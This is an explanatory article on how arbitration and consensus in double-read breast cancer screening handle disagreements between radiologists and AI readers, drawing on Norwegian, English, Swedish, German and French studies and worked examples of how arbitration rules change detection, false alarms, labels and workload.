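Arbitration spared about 17,000 women a recall, and the programme made 5,432 fewer recalls than the first reader alone would have. The programme found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged. That is close to the 11 or 12% that the Norwegian figures imply for a single reader. Double reading with arbitration appears to find more cancers with fewer recalls than the first reader alone.

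The gain is probably a little smaller than 627, because the 7,055 cancers include only those the programme found. They leave out any tumour that the first reader flagged but arbitration dismissed, although a programme with only one reader would have recalled the woman. The English figures don't show how often this happened. In Norway, when the readers disagreed, consensus dismissed about one woman with cancer for every two it recalled, so the number may not be trivial.

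The readers were not always independent either. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that only 12 of the 33 centres hid the first reader's opinion from the second. At the rest, the second reader could look it up. Someone who knows that a colleague has judged a mammogram normal may be less inclined to flag it, and the two readers would then miss more of the same cancers.

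Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also found that 30.5% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the cancers the first reader had flagged. The invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm rather than 16.7 mm, involved fewer lymph nodes, and tended to be of lower grade, meaning that the cells looked less aggressive. Screening is meant to find dangerous cancers early, but a small, low-grade cancer might never have caused trouble. Yee quotes the researchers' caution that "some may be overdiagnosed".

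### Local consensus meetings

Audits of consensus meetings at individual hospitals show how much adjudicators' habits vary. *Consensus approach to discrepancies arising from independent double reading of screening mammograms* (Hiscock and Hurst, 2008) reviews six years of disagreements at the Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital. Robinson and Johnston did the same for two years at a unit in Northern Ireland, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). *The value of arbitration in a breast screening programme* (Gilchrist, 2004) describes 761 arbitrated cases.

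| Source | Women discussed | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiscock and Hurst | 4,206 | 1,942 (46%) | 161 (8%) |
| Robinson and Johnston | 815 | 312 (38%) | 40 (13%) |
| Gilchrist | 761 | 27 (4%) | 10 (37%) |
| Martiniussen and colleagues, disagreements only | 35,818 | 8,810 (25%) | 697 (8%) |

In Gilchrist's audit, more than a third of the women the arbitrators recalled had cancer, which makes these arbitrators look the most precise. But the published summary gives no follow-up for the 734 women they did not recall. Strict arbitrators will nearly always have a high positive predictive value, because they recall only the most obvious cases. A hospital that judged its arbitrators by this figure would reward them for dismissing findings.

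The number of cases that reach a meeting also depends on what counts as a flag. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes a Dublin centre where readers disagreed on 1.3% of 187,333 screenings. In Norway, where a rating of "probably benign" is enough to send a case to discussion, the figure was 7.4%.

Hiscock and Hurst did check what happened to the 2,264 women whom the meetings returned to routine screening, and counted only three missed cancers, or 1.3 per 1,000. That seems far better than Norway's 3.9 interval cancers per 1,000 dismissed women. But Hiscock and Hurst counted a cancer as missed only if it appeared at the spot the meeting had discussed, while the Norwegian researchers counted any cancer in either breast. Much of the difference may come from this choice rather than from better decisions.

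### The limits of follow-up as truth

A stricter count requires someone to review the original images. *Film reading in the East Midlands Breast Screening Programme* (Jenkins, Murphy and colleagues, 2014) compared the reading histories of 268,067 women in England. Interval cancers occurred in 6.1 to 7.7 per 1,000 women if at least one reader had wanted a recall, and in 2.9 per 1,000 if neither had. This resembles the Norwegian pattern, although the flagged groups here include women who did have further tests.

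Radiological review then classed only a minority of these interval cancers as false negatives, meaning that the readers had missed them. The share was 10.9% in the flagged groups and 4.1% among women both readers had passed. Multiplying these shares by the interval-cancer rates gives about 0.7 to 0.8 missed cancers per 1,000 flagged women and 0.12 per 1,000 of the others. Flagged women were therefore around six times as likely to have had a missed cancer, although their overall interval-cancer rate was only two or three times as high. This strengthens the case that the discarded flags contained real signals.

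If the East Midlands shares held in Norway, which is a rough assumption, about 30 of the 735 interval cancers that both readers passed would be true misses, along with about 13 of the 117 that consensus dismissed. Agreements would still account for more missed cancers than dismissals, but by a little over two to one, compared with about six to one for all interval cancers.

Other reviewers would count a different number of missed cancers. In the reviews Martiniussen and colleagues cite, experts could find 20 to 25% of interval cancers on earlier images, which is several times the East Midlands share of false negatives. Reviewers have to judge whether the original reader should have acted on a faint trace, so the reference standard for a missed cancer depends partly on another fallible reading of the same images.

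Next-round cancers are even harder to interpret, because a new tumour has had more time to appear. Martiniussen and colleagues could also trace only 392,677 of the women in their study to a second screening, so some later cancers are missing from their counts.

Follow-up can also mislead in the opposite direction, when screening finds a cancer that would never have caused harm (*overdiagnosis*). Suppose one reader flags a small patch of DCIS that would never have harmed the woman. If the arbitrator recalls her, a biopsy finds cancer and the record shows a correct recall. If the arbitrator dismisses the finding, and she stays well and her next mammogram is normal, the record shows a correct dismissal. Follow-up would confirm either decision, but only the dismissal would spare her unnecessary treatment. An arbitrator who recalled many such women would have a higher measured sensitivity without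 having helped any of them.

A biopsy can't show whether a particular cancer belongs in this group. Some of the extra cancers that the English second readers found probably do, since many were small or confined to the ducts, but about 70% were invasive. In a British Society of Breast Radiology abstract, Kimura, Hobson and colleagues looked at 132 cancers that only one reader had flagged over five years at a hospital trust in Swindon. Three-quarters were invasive, and 28% of those were grade 3, the most aggressive grade. One reader's flag and an arbitrator's agreement probably mattered a great deal for the women with those cancers.

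## Do arbitrators treat an AI's reading like a colleague's?

In the Norwegian and English records, the adjudicators weighed one colleague's opinion against another's. When one reader is an AI, the arbitrator instead compares a radiologist's opinion with boxes that a program has drawn on the image, and usually knows which is which. Arbitrators who demand more evidence before siding with the AI will produce labels that make it look worse than it is, like the adjudicator who favoured the human in the 10,000-case example. If they defer to the AI, their labels will make it look better than it is.

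Equal treatment would mean that two women with the same chance of having cancer are equally likely to be recalled, whether the AI or a human reader flagged them. Nobody can observe a woman's chance of having cancer when the panel meets, so researchers have to infer the arbitrators' standards from which women the panel recalled and which women were found to have cancer.

### Lone flags in the ScreenTrustCAD trial

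In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in live screening, two radiologists and an AI (Lunit's Insight MMG) independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) compared the outcomes of these discussions for each combination of flags. The last column below divides their cancer counts by the number of flagged women.

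| Who flagged the woman | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per recalled woman | Cancers per flagged woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
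| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28% |

The number of women flagged only by the AI was almost the same as the number flagged only by one radiologist. The panel recalled three times as many women from the radiologist-only group, but twice as many cancers were found in the AI-only group. The last column understates this difference because the AI's 1.0% comes from testing one flagged woman in 22, leaving the other 1,800 untested, while the radiologists' 0.5% comes from testing one in seven.

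The panel recalled 57% of the women flagged by two radiologists but only 39% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI, even though the second group turned out to have cancer nearly seven times as often.

### Why the yields cannot prove a stricter bar

Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer seems to exceed a fixed threshold. If the women it recalls after an AI flag have cancer far more often than those it recalls after a radiologist's flag, the obvious explanation is that the panel applied a higher threshold to the AI's flags. It would then be sending home some women flagged by the AI whom it would have recalled if a colleague had flagged them.

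Yields can differ even when a panel applies the same bar to everyone, because the bar applies to the least convincing woman recalled, while the yield is an average over all the women recalled. Economists who study police searches call this the problem of infra-marginality. In an invented example, a panel recalls anyone who seems to have at least a 2% chance of cancer, regardless of who flagged her. Among 1,000 women whom only the AI flagged, 40 have a fairly clear mass and a 25% chance of cancer, while the other 960 show very little and have a 0.5% chance. Among 1,000 whom one radiologist flagged, 140 have a doubtful shadow and a 3.5% chance, while the other 860 have a 0.2% chance. The panel recalls 40 women from the AI's group and finds about ten cancers, and recalls 140 from the radiologist's group and finds about five. Those figures are close to the Swedish ones.

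According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the trial's researchers suspect that radiologists rely less on the AI than on each other, but add that its flags may rest on "image signs that are less obvious for a radiologist". A panel that sees nothing where the AI flagged something therefore isn't necessarily prejudiced against it. The title of Grimm's (2025) accompanying editorial, *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*, is much firmer than the evidence, though AuntMinnie also quotes Grimm as wanting longer follow-up.

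The gap per flagged woman is much smaller when only invasive cancers are counted. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports invasive cancer in 13% of women recalled on the AI's flag alone and 3.07% of those recalled on one radiologist's. These percentages imply that 10 or 11 of the AI's 19 cancers were invasive, as were 8 of the radiologists' 9. That is a little under 0.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, against 0.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The counts are also low enough for chance to matter. If lone flags from both sources were equally likely to lead to a cancer, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 9 would happen about 9% of the time.

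Follow-up of the dismissed women would be far more informative. If interval cancers were more common among the 1,800 women dismissed after an AI flag than among the 1,595 dismissed after a radiologist's, the panel would have been dismissing better evidence in the first group. The researchers planned an interval-cancer analysis to test this. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published interval-cancer results from another Swedish trial, MASAI. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. But the AI in MASAI decided which mammograms needed two readers and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists while they read, so the trial's results cannot show what happens to a flag that only an AI has raised.

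### The same pattern with an AI as third reader

A German study reproduced the Swedish pattern with different software. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each of 15,356 women's mammograms without seeing the AI's results. The AI program, Transpara, also read them. A consensus conference, which could see the AI's output, then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. Subtracting the published totals from one another separates the flags by source.

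| Who flagged the woman | Women discussed | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per recalled woman | Cancers per discussed woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| One or both radiologists, not the AI | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 | 33% | 25% |

The conference recalled women flagged only by the AI at less than half the rate of women flagged by radiologists, but those it recalled were about twice as likely to have cancer. The gap is narrower than in Sweden, and the number of cancers per flag was equal. The comparison slightly favours the radiologists because their row includes women whom both radiologists had flagged.

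For most of the nine invasive cancers that only the AI had flagged, the conference found something at the marked spot but recorded a different reason for concern. The software reported a density, while the conference described a distortion of the surrounding tissue.

All nine were of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type, so the ten extra cancers may include some that would never have caused harm. The 13 cancers the AI missed included four that were *triple-negative*, an aggressive type that lacks the three usual targets for drug treatment. The study did not follow participants long enough to find interval cancers, so it cannot show how many of the 712 dismissed AI-only flags were correct.

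In Ng, Oberije and colleagues' *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023), the extra review happened after two readers had decided against recall. The AI sent between 7% and 11% of cases to that review, depending on the phase of the project. The reviews raised the recall rate by only 0.28 percentage points. The 70 additional recalls found 24 additional cancers, or about one for every three recalls, compared with one in five for the programme as a whole. Reviewers again seem to have held the AI's flags to a demanding standard, though an average yield cannot prove it.

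### How arbitration removed the AI's early catches

Warren and colleagues had the follow-up that the Swedish and German analyses lacked. They used old NHS mammograms, keeping both original readers in the human arm and replacing the second reader with Google's program in the AI arm. Google employees were among the paper's authors. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained. Working readers carried out 8,732 new arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

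The table shows how many women were flagged by at least one reader before arbitration, and how many still had a recall decision afterwards. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Outcome for the woman | Women | Human arm, before → after | AI arm, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | 352 | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
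| Next-round cancer | 235 | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |
| No cancer | 44,879 | about 3,900 → 1,570 | about 5,300 → 1,440 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the next-round cancers, more than twice the human arm's share. After arbitration, those figures fell to 8.8% and 8.1%, so the AI arm lost most of its potential for earlier diagnosis. Its lead over the human arm in overall sensitivity shrank from almost 10 percentage points to 1.2, and chance could explain the remaining lead. The AI arm passed the study's main test, which required it to be no more than 5 points worse than two human readers.

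The AI flagged 3,124 arbitrated women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them (74%). They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. Of these, 13 had cancers found at the original screening, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers.

Judging from its published sensitivity, the AI on its own flagged about 105 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers. The arbitrators overruled 80 of those flags, or 76%, nearly the same as the 74% they overruled for women without cancer. For cancers found later, the arbitrators therefore sorted the AI's flags no better than random selection at the same overall recall rate would have. They did far better on cancers found at the original screening, where they overruled only about 4% of the AI's flags.

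The flags that arbitrators dismissed were still informative. Of the 2,400 women on whom the arbitrators overruled the AI, 80 (3.3%) were later diagnosed with cancer, either between screenings or at the next round, compared with 0.8% of all women who had no cancer found at the original screening. Scoring the AI against the arbitrators' decisions would count all 2,400 flags as false alarms.

### Was the AI right or lucky?

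An AI can flag a woman who has cancer but mark a harmless spot instead of the tumour. Warren and colleagues checked for this using the tumour's location, which experts had recorded for 84 of the 93 women. If nobody had found the tumour at the time, the experts recorded where it later appeared.

- In 24 women, the AI had marked the tumour and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the tumour along with other areas.
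- In 4 women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.
- In 36, it had not marked the tumour at all.

An arbitrator who saw normal tissue in the AI's box in one of those 36 women was right about that spot, but the study counts the decision not to recall her as a mistake because she had cancer. A recall might still have found the tumour, since further imaging can cover more than the marked spot, though the AI would have deserved little credit for it.

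Some hits are bound to occur by chance. The program put at least one box on 7% of the women without cancer. If it had flagged the 371 women with later cancers at the same rate, it would have flagged about 26 of them, roughly a quarter of the 105 it did flag. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly et al., 2026) allows a separate estimate. It reports that the same program's hits on interval and next-round cancers were in the correct breast 88% and 86% of the time, and on the exact tumour 58% and 53% of the time. A chance mark should fall in the wrong breast as often as in the right one, so with 12 to 14% in the wrong breast, about a quarter of the hits were probably due to chance.

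The 48 women in whom the AI marked at least one tumour are therefore a better measure of the cancers that arbitration missed than the full 93. Even among those 48, some had tumours that no person could have recognised at the time.

The arbitrators could also compare a woman's mammograms with earlier ones, which they knew the AI didn't analyse. A spot that looks suspicious on one image may look harmless if it has not changed in three years. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. When earlier images were available for the 93 women, the arbitrators reported that these had changed their decision in about two-thirds of cases, though the figure was nearly as high (60%) in the AI arm generally.

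Arbitrators also received the two opinions in different forms. The paperwork included a human reader's written comments and sketches, but the AI supplied only boxes, with no score or explanation. Among women whose cancers the AI marked but arbitrators dismissed, it had drawn an average of 1.27 false boxes per woman, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. A correct box is easier to dismiss when there are wrong ones beside it. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the program, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 said it marked too many calcifications (specks of calcium, which are often harmless). Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before.

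### A standard of truth that earlier readers helped to write

The human arm's perfect score in the first row of the NHS table was guaranteed, because that row included only women whom the original readers had flagged. When the AI alone flagged a woman in these old records, though, nobody had recalled her or taken a biopsy, so the flag counted as correct only if a cancer was found within 39 months. If she had a slow-growing tumour that her next screening also missed, the AI's correct flag counted as a false alarm.

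The German figures show how much this can matter, because there the conference did recall women whom only the AI had flagged. The study found 115 cancers, of which the two radiologists had flagged 105 (a sensitivity of 91%) and the AI 102 (89%). If the programme had recalled only women flagged by a radiologist, the ten cancers that only the AI flagged would have been missing from the count, and the radiologists' sensitivity would have been 100% and the AI's 88%.

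Lucky hits, including flags on women whose tumours appeared only later, create a bias in the other direction by adding to the AI's apparent early detection. The NHS results don't show which bias is larger.

The first row also shows how inconsistent arbitrators are. When new pairs of readers arbitrated the human arm with the original readers' opinions in front of them, they sent home 26 of the 352 women whom the programme had recalled. In the AI arm they sent home 24. Repeating the arbitration seems to cause a loss of about 7%, whether the first reader's partner was a human or the AI. It would be easy to blame the AI for this loss if the study had compared the AI arm with the original decisions instead of arbitrating both arms again.

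### Hiding who made the mark

The Swedish panel and the NHS arbitrators always knew when a mark came from an AI. An experiment in Strasbourg separated the effect of a mark from the effect of knowing its source. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each case came with a first reader's marks, which the radiologist could keep, dismiss or add to. The radiologists had the final decision, so they acted as adjudicators, but they reviewed every case, including those where they agreed with the first reader.

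The researchers independently randomised whether the first reader was one of five other radiologists or an AI program, Breast-SlimView, and whether the second reader learned which it was. All the marks were plain boxes, so that their appearance would not reveal whether a radiologist or the AI had made them.

The second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from the AI. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading, in a statistical model that held constant whether that reading was right. Most of the difference came from dismissing false alarms. Telling the second readers that the marks came from an AI raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. The reported test statistic fits 440 readings in each condition, which would mean about 60 corrections without the AI label and 84 with it.

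Despite this scrutiny, final decisions were right less often in readings that started with the AI (80.8%) than in those that started with a radiologist (85.0%), because the AI raised many more false alarms and the second readers accepted a good number of them. The second readers removed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcifications and 46% of those about small ones, but only 21% of those about benign masses.

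The second readers also dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI but none from a colleague. They knew the source of seven of these flags but not of the other six. Unless they could guess which boxes were the AI's, something about the marks themselves, rather than distrust of the AI, must have made them less convincing. The tumours were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, which supports the Swedish researchers' suggestion that findings flagged only by an AI are harder for people to see. The support is modest because four radiologists read every case, so the 13 dismissals may involve only a few different tumours.

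The setting also differed from screening. Well over a third of the women had cancer, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms. At ordinary cancer rates, they would have recalled 17 to 21% of women, compared with about 4% in the English programme. The randomised comparisons between AI and human marks are still sound, but arbitrators in live screening start from a much stronger presumption that a woman is healthy.

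### When readers defer to the AI

Other experiments found that readers trusted an AI too much. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand's *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They double-read the images and held consensus discussions without AI, then repeated both steps at least six weeks later with the AI's scores and marks on the screen. The software was Lunit's Insight MMG, which was also used in ScreenTrustCAD, where the panel mostly dismissed cases that only the AI had flagged.

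With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it, and recalled 16 that they had missed. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The total number of errors fell from 196 to 148, but more of them were missed cancers.

In their individual readings, the first and second readers withdrew a total of 168 flags after seeing the AI's output, and added only six. Of the women whose flags were withdrawn, 57 had cancer. The imbalance is partly due to the program's threshold, which the researchers had set for ordinary screening. At that threshold, the program flagged far fewer women than the radiologists did, so it had more chances to contradict a flag than to suggest one. The radiologists mainly withdrew flags they were unsure about. They withdrew 30% and 48% of the flags they had given a middling suspicion score, but almost none of those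 they considered highly suspicious.

In the experiment, the session with AI always came second, so some of the change could come from reading the images again. The results do agree with earlier work that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite, in which radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions of both kinds, and less experienced radiologists did so more often.

In an eye-tracking study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists coped well with false AI flags and kept good specificity even though they spent less time looking at the images. A wrongly clean AI reading was riskier because it could cut short their own search for a tumour.

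### What separates too much trust from too little

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The ScreenTrustCAD panel gave little weight to the AI when it flagged something, while radiologists in the reader experiment gave the same AI a great deal of weight when it flagged nothing. Either habit leads to fewer recalls, and one person could easily have both.

When the AI flags a spot, the radiologist can examine it and reject the flag, but when the AI flags nothing, the radiologist has no particular spot to check and can more easily stop looking. The low rate of cancer among arbitrated cases also encourages radiologists to reject flags. Of the 8,732 NHS arbitrations, 8,148 concerned women without cancer. In ScreenTrustCAD, someone who dismissed every flag that only the AI had raised would have missed one known cancer per hundred women. Arbitrators probably get uneven feedback as well,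 since they can learn of an unnecessary recall much sooner than of a cancer they dismissed.

Timing probably matters just as much. The Swedish and German radiologists recorded their own opinions before seeing the AI's, so when only the AI flagged a mammogram, its flag contradicted two colleagues who had already passed it. In the reader experiment, the radiologists could see the AI's opinion while they were still deciding, and the findings they gave up were the ones they had been least sure of.

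The two habits damage adjudicated labels in different ways. When a panel dismisses a correct AI flag, the label is wrong, but the disagreement stays in the records and someone can re-examine it. When a radiologist sees the AI's clean reading first and drops a correct suspicion, both readings are wrong and the records show no disagreement. Showing readers the AI's output early can therefore make the AI and the human appear to agree more while removing the evidence of their mistakes.

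No study has varied timing, cancer prevalence, experience and the type of AI error together, so their relative importance is uncertain. Only the effect of revealing an opinion's source has been tested in a randomised experiment, and the radiologists in it had also received a one-page summary of the program's accuracy and common failures. Knowing that an opinion came from an AI may help mainly when people know what that AI tends to get wrong.

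Programmes can also tell arbitrators explicitly when to recall a woman. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study known as GEMINI, two or three senior readers reviewed women whom the normal process had decided not to recall but the AI had flagged. The researchers told them to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer, as well as those with visibly suspicious findings. This instruction covers the kind of tumour that arbitrators in London and Strasbourg tended to dismiss, but it also leads to more recalls among healthy women.

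## Which rule should settle a disagreement?

Instructions like GEMINI's affect how reviewers decide the cases they are given. A screening programme can also change which cases go to an arbitrator, or not use one. It can act whenever either reader flags a case, or only when both do. It can have a third reader decide the disagreements, or have the readers confer until they agree. Some services arbitrate every flag, even those the readers agree on. Two other rules apply only to AI. Its most confident flags can skip arbitration, or it can count as the second reader only when it agrees with the first.

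### One population under six rules

Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 100 of them are ill. A human reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and an AI has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 93%. Their errors are independent among the ill and among the healthy. Of the 100 ill people, both readers flag 68, only the human flags 12, only the AI flags 17, and both miss 3. Of the 9,900 healthy people, both flag about 35, only the human flags 460, and only the AI flags 658. An arbitrator reviews the cases on which the readers disagree, recalling 75% of the ill people and dismissing 85% of the healthy people in that group.

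| Rule | Ill people found | False alarms | Cases arbitrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either reader flags | 97 | 1,153 | 0 |
| Act only if both flag | 68 | 35 | 0 |
| Third reader decides disagreements | 90 | 202 | 1,148 |
| Arbitrate every flag | 86 | 185 | 1,250 |
| Confident AI flags skip arbitration | 91 | 219 | 1,123 |
| AI counts only when it agrees with the human | 90 | 128 | 486 |

The lower half of the table needs a few more assumptions. When both readers have flagged someone, the arbitrator upholds the flag for 95% of those who are ill and dismisses it for half of those who are healthy. Among the people flagged only by the AI, it is highly confident about 25, of whom 5 are ill. The second human, who reads a case when the AI disagrees with the first, is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. The table has no row for conferring because the result depends on who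 persuades whom.

Requiring both flags produces the most accurate labels, with 67 wrong out of 10,000, against about 213 when a third reader settles disagreements. But it misses almost a third of the ill people. Using a third reader finds 22 more of them, with about eight extra false alarms for each one found. Acting on either flag finds another seven, with about 130 more false alarms for each. None of the rules finds the three ill people whom both readers miss. The best choice of rule depends on how much harm a missed illness and a false alarm do.

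### Which errors end up in the labels

The rule also determines which of the AI's errors can appear in its score. The AI's true sensitivity is 85% whichever rule is used. If a flag from either reader makes a case positive, none of the AI's flags can count as a false alarm, so its apparent specificity is 100%. But every flag that only the human raised counts as an AI miss, so its apparent sensitivity is 62%. If a positive label requires both flags, the AI has flagged every positive case, and its apparent sensitivity is 100%. If a third reader settles disagreements, its apparent sensitivity is 73%, mainly because the third reader upholds about 69 of the human's false alarms and each one counts as an illness the AI missed. These figures assume that no later tests correct the labels.

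If every flag goes to arbitration, the arbitrator can dismiss an illness that both readers caught. Results from the two London centres in the study by Warren and colleagues weakly suggest that this happens. When new arbitrators reviewed the human readers' cases, they decided against recalling 18 of 183 women with screen-detected cancers at the centre that arbitrated every recall, and 8 of 169 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

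Warren and colleagues suggest sending women straight to recall if the AI is very confident. Their arbitrators dismissed most of the cases the AI caught early, which supports this rule. In the example, though, the arbitrator would have recalled most of the five ill people anyway, so skipping arbitration finds only about one more and adds 17 false alarms. The rule is worthwhile only if the AI's confident flags are much more precise than in the example, and programmes need follow-up to find out whether they are.

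Some proposals go further and let the AI decide alone whenever it is confident. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch simulation that reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection. According to the medical publisher AJMC, the AI was uncertain about 61.9% of 41,471 examinations, which went to radiologists, and about a fifth of the recalls would have happened without a radiologist. In a prospective study covered in Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, an AI cleared about two-thirds of examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. When the AI decides alone, its errors go directly into the labels, and no disagreement can reveal them because nobody else has read the case.

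### Discussion or a vote?

When people confer, they can exchange reasons as well as answers. An AI that only draws boxes on an image cannot explain them, so in practice people discuss the boxes without its input. If the only person involved is the original human reader, that reader adjudicates their own disagreement with the AI.

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared discussion with voting on 1,100 chest X-rays. Two panels of three radiologists each judged every image for six findings. The members first answered alone, then discussed their disagreements anonymously online, usually for up to two rounds. The researchers measured how well the two panels' answers matched on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement.

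| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if any reader flags | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Opacity in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The best rule depended on why the readers disagreed. Radiologists mostly disagreed about fractures because some had overlooked them, and once one reader pointed to a fracture, the others generally accepted it. A majority vote would have discarded many fractures that only one reader had spotted. For fluid in the lungs, the readers drew the line between normal and abnormal in different places, and discussion helped most. For lung opacities, they disagreed about what a visible shadow was, so accepting any reader's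 flag was no more consistent than asking one reader.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, because the study had no reference standard and two panels with similar training can make the same mistake. They still suggest that one rule may not suit every kind of case. When only the AI marks a fracture, a person can often settle the question by looking at the spot. But when only the AI reports mild fluid, it may be using a lower threshold than the radiologist, and an arbitrator without a written definition can only apply a third threshold.

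### How the rule changes the workload

Replacing one of two human readers with an AI halves the initial human readings but creates more disagreements. Warren and colleagues found that arbitrations rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of cases at the NHS centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the centre that arbitrated every recall.

The increase was smaller at the second centre partly because its human readers already flagged many women. Before arbitration, the two human readers had together cleared 93.6% of healthy women at the first centre but only 88.8% at the second. After arbitration, the figures were almost identical, at 96.4% and 96.6%. Readers may flag more freely when they know a colleague will check every flag. If so, changing a programme's arbitration rule would probably also change how often its readers flag women.

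The AI's threshold matters as well. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) simulated a different AI on 275,900 past cases from Britain and Hungary, and the arbitration rate rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. At the British sites, that AI wrongly flagged about 10% of healthy women, compared with 3 to 5% for the first human readers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) tried two stricter thresholds on Danish records. Matching the AI to the first reader's sensitivity raised the arbitration rate from 2.9% to 5.1%, and matching it to the first reader's specificity raised the rate to 4.0%.

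Total reading time usually falls even when arbitrations increase. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that across five NHS services, an AI second reader would increase arbitrations by 60% but reduce reading time by 32%, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. But the savings may not go to the people who need them, because some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. In those services, an AI could reduce the radiographers' work while giving senior readers more to do.

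A programme can avoid most of the extra arbitrations by using the AI as a *supporting reader*. If the AI agrees with the first human, their shared answer stands. If it disagrees, a second human reads the case and the AI's answer no longer counts, so an arbitrator is normally needed only if the two humans differ. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) simulated this rule on 280,594 past cases. About 2% of cases went to arbitration, compared with 13% when the AI was a full second reader. The rule also removed 87% of the second human readings, with no meaningful loss on any screening measure.

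Saving this work makes the check less independent. No second human sees the 87% of cases on which the AI and the first reader agree, so a tumour that both miss goes undetected, even if another person would have spotted it. The second human also knows that the AI and the first reader disagreed on every case in the list, and can work out the AI's answer if the first reader's is visible. The simulation used second readings from ordinary screening, and the paper calls for research on how readers would behave when every case is contested.

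The rule also makes it harder for the AI to correct a human mistake. If only the AI flags a woman, a second human must flag her too, and then an arbitrator must agree. The worked example assumed that the second human would catch 80% of the illnesses the first had missed, but the English screening records suggest that two humans miss the same illnesses much more often than that. If the second human caught only 40% of the first's misses, while still catching 80% of illnesses overall, the rule would find about 85 ill people instead of 90. The AI would also look worse when judged by the resulting labels, because so few of its lone flags would be upheld.

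### The ruling that old records lack

Most of these workload figures, and many published estimates of how well an AI would do as a second reader, come from old records. Such studies keep one human's original decision, replace the other's with the AI's, and work out what would have happened next. If both humans cleared a woman and the AI flags her, she would go to arbitration, but the records contain no arbitrator's decision because the humans agreed. That decision is also missing when both humans recalled a woman without arbitration and the AI would have cleared her.

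*Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell, 2024) examined 108,970 screenings in Western Australia. In 20,120 of them (18%), the AI disagreed with a radiologist and no arbitrator had ruled on the case.

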